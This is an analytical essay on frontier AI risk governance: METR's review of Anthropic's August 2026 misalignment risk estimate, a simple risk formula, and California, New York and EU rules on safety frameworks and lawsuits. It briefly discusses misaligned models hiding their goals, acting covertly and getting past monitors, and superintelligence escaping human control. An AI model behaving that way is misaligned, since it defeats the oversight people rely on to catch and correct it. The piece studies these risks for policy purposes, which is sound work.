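In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

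Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

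A simple formula shows why it matters which reason is doing the work:

risk = c × m × f

Here c is the chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, m is the chance that it has goals that would lead it to try, and f is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. Anthropic's arguments roughly match these three terms. It thinks its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

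Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 2%, m is 5% and f is 50%. The risk is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If a later model raises c to 80% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2%, or one in 50. To bring the risk back to its original level, Anthropic would have to make m × f forty times smaller. The real problem is probably harder, because a more capable model would also be better at hiding its goals and getting past monitors, which would raise f.

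Amodei's forecast implies that c will rise. Powerful AI, as he defines it, would very likely be able to do serious covert harm. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, as he expects, Anthropic will need to show by then that its models are well aligned or that its safeguards can contain them. Anthropic retired the only dated alignment goal on its roadmap the day before METR published its review.

One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Even without a sudden change, a review goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's report covered its models as of July 15, and by the time METR's review came out 97 days later, Anthropic had released two newer models. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 84% in 97 days.

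A company can also be wrong about safeguards it already has, so announcing a safeguard doesn't prove it is ready. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed earlier, and then raised its estimate of that risk for the past period.

METR's October review, its May review, and its November review of the risks from automated research all covered models Anthropic already had. None of them tested whether the company's safeguards would be ready for the AI its chief executive predicts.

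Few other organisations could do this work. METR, a small nonprofit, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which give it access to their models. It also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, so the companies and a regulator are relying on the same organisation.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires some AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It applies to those that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state's attorney general can seek penalties against developers that don't comply.

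The European Union's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers can show that they comply by following the Act's voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a safety framework, put it into effect and give it to the European AI Office. It only has to publish a summary, and only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

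New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its rules on frameworks closely follow California's.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Must the company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
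| Changes to the framework | Yearly review; publish important changes with reasons within 30 days | The same | Log each change with reasons; keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art" |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's penalty is tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes, or $68 billion a year. The European fine, at 3% of a year's revenue, would be about $2 billion, which could influence whether a company delays a model. The American penalties would work mostly by embarrassing companies and drawing investors' attention.

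### Can a company still weaken its framework?

Under California's law, a company can rewrite its framework just before a threshold would oblige it to act. Suppose it learns on March 1 that a model has reached a level that requires it to halt under its framework. The law doesn't stop it from amending the framework on March 2 and continuing. It would have until April 1 to publish the new text with a justification, but the law doesn't require the justification to be good.

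Companies have already made such changes with the law in force. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause and published its reasons the same day. In April, Meta removed its instruction to stop. Both cases show how little the rule on amendments restrains companies, though they don't establish that either company broke the law.

European regulators have more grounds to act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code requires a company's safety framework to be at least state-of-the-art after any update. The AI Office could argue that a company no longer meets that standard if it drops a safeguard its rivals still use. That would be harder to argue if all the leading companies dropped the safeguard together, as they have done with their promises to pause.

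Companies can also keep their strictest promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, which Future of Life Institute notes defines the danger from automated research differently from the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's document for California and the EU has no threshold for self-improvement. Companies have a reason to put less in a framework they are legally required to follow, and the thresholds most closely tied to their leaders' forecasts would be the hardest to keep.

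California's law has a second rule that covers some of this gap. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore still face a penalty if it told the public it was following its voluntary policy while ignoring it.

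Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An auditor could report that a company had weakened its framework, but the report would not reverse the change. Federal officials want auditors sooner. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

To prevent a company from weakening its own rules at the last moment, a government needs a standard that the company doesn't write. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would partly provide one. Companies would have to follow their frameworks, certify each year that they had, and hire an independent evaluator. They could still amend a framework if it described the process for doing so. But in one version of the proposal, an agency could block new models if either the company's assessment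 or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, regardless of the framework. The proposal also explicitly covers automated research and would require risk reports every six months, or more often if AI progress accelerates.

Congress is now considering bills that go further, including one with government-set safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of that bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher. Several of the leaders' timelines are currently shorter than the time legislation would need to take effect.

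### Could lawsuits make leaders quieter?

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

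The suit may fail before a court considers those warnings. Private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law generally have to show they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is in the future. But if the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could ask for internal forecasts and safety plans, and might learn more about the gap between them than any outside assessor has.

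This gives company lawyers an obvious reason to ask for silence. The most damaging statement in court would combine a near date with an admission that the safeguards don't exist. OpenAI came close in September when it said it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, 18 months before its target for an automated researcher. Anthropic did much the same in May, when it doubted that isolated networks were feasible before powerful AI might arrive. Such statements also help outsiders most, because they can compare the forecast with the safeguard without guessing.

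So far the suit has not stopped lab leaders from speaking publicly. Eighteen days after the nonprofits filed it, Amodei published his second essay on pacing, and Altman and Brockman warned that superintelligence could escape human control. The following week, Altman said humanity was on the eve of the singularity. Years of earlier warnings are already on record, so one more adds little to a company's legal exposure.

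Silence also has legal risks. Investors can sue over a serious omission from a prospectus, and a leader who privately expected a catastrophe but publicly played it down could break California's rule on misleading statements. The safest approach legally is probably to warn that AI is dangerous and coming soon without naming a year, a capability or an unfinished safeguard. Altman's latest remark is vague in this way, though he was speaking vaguely about AGI long before the suit.

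If other leaders did the same, they would still sound candid, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a safeguard was late. Regulators could avoid this by requiring companies to confidentially file their forecasts and the dates they expect each safeguard to be ready. Anthropic has proposed something similar, in which independent evaluators could question a company about its models, its safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe. The proposal doesn't mention forecasts of when more capable AI will arrive.
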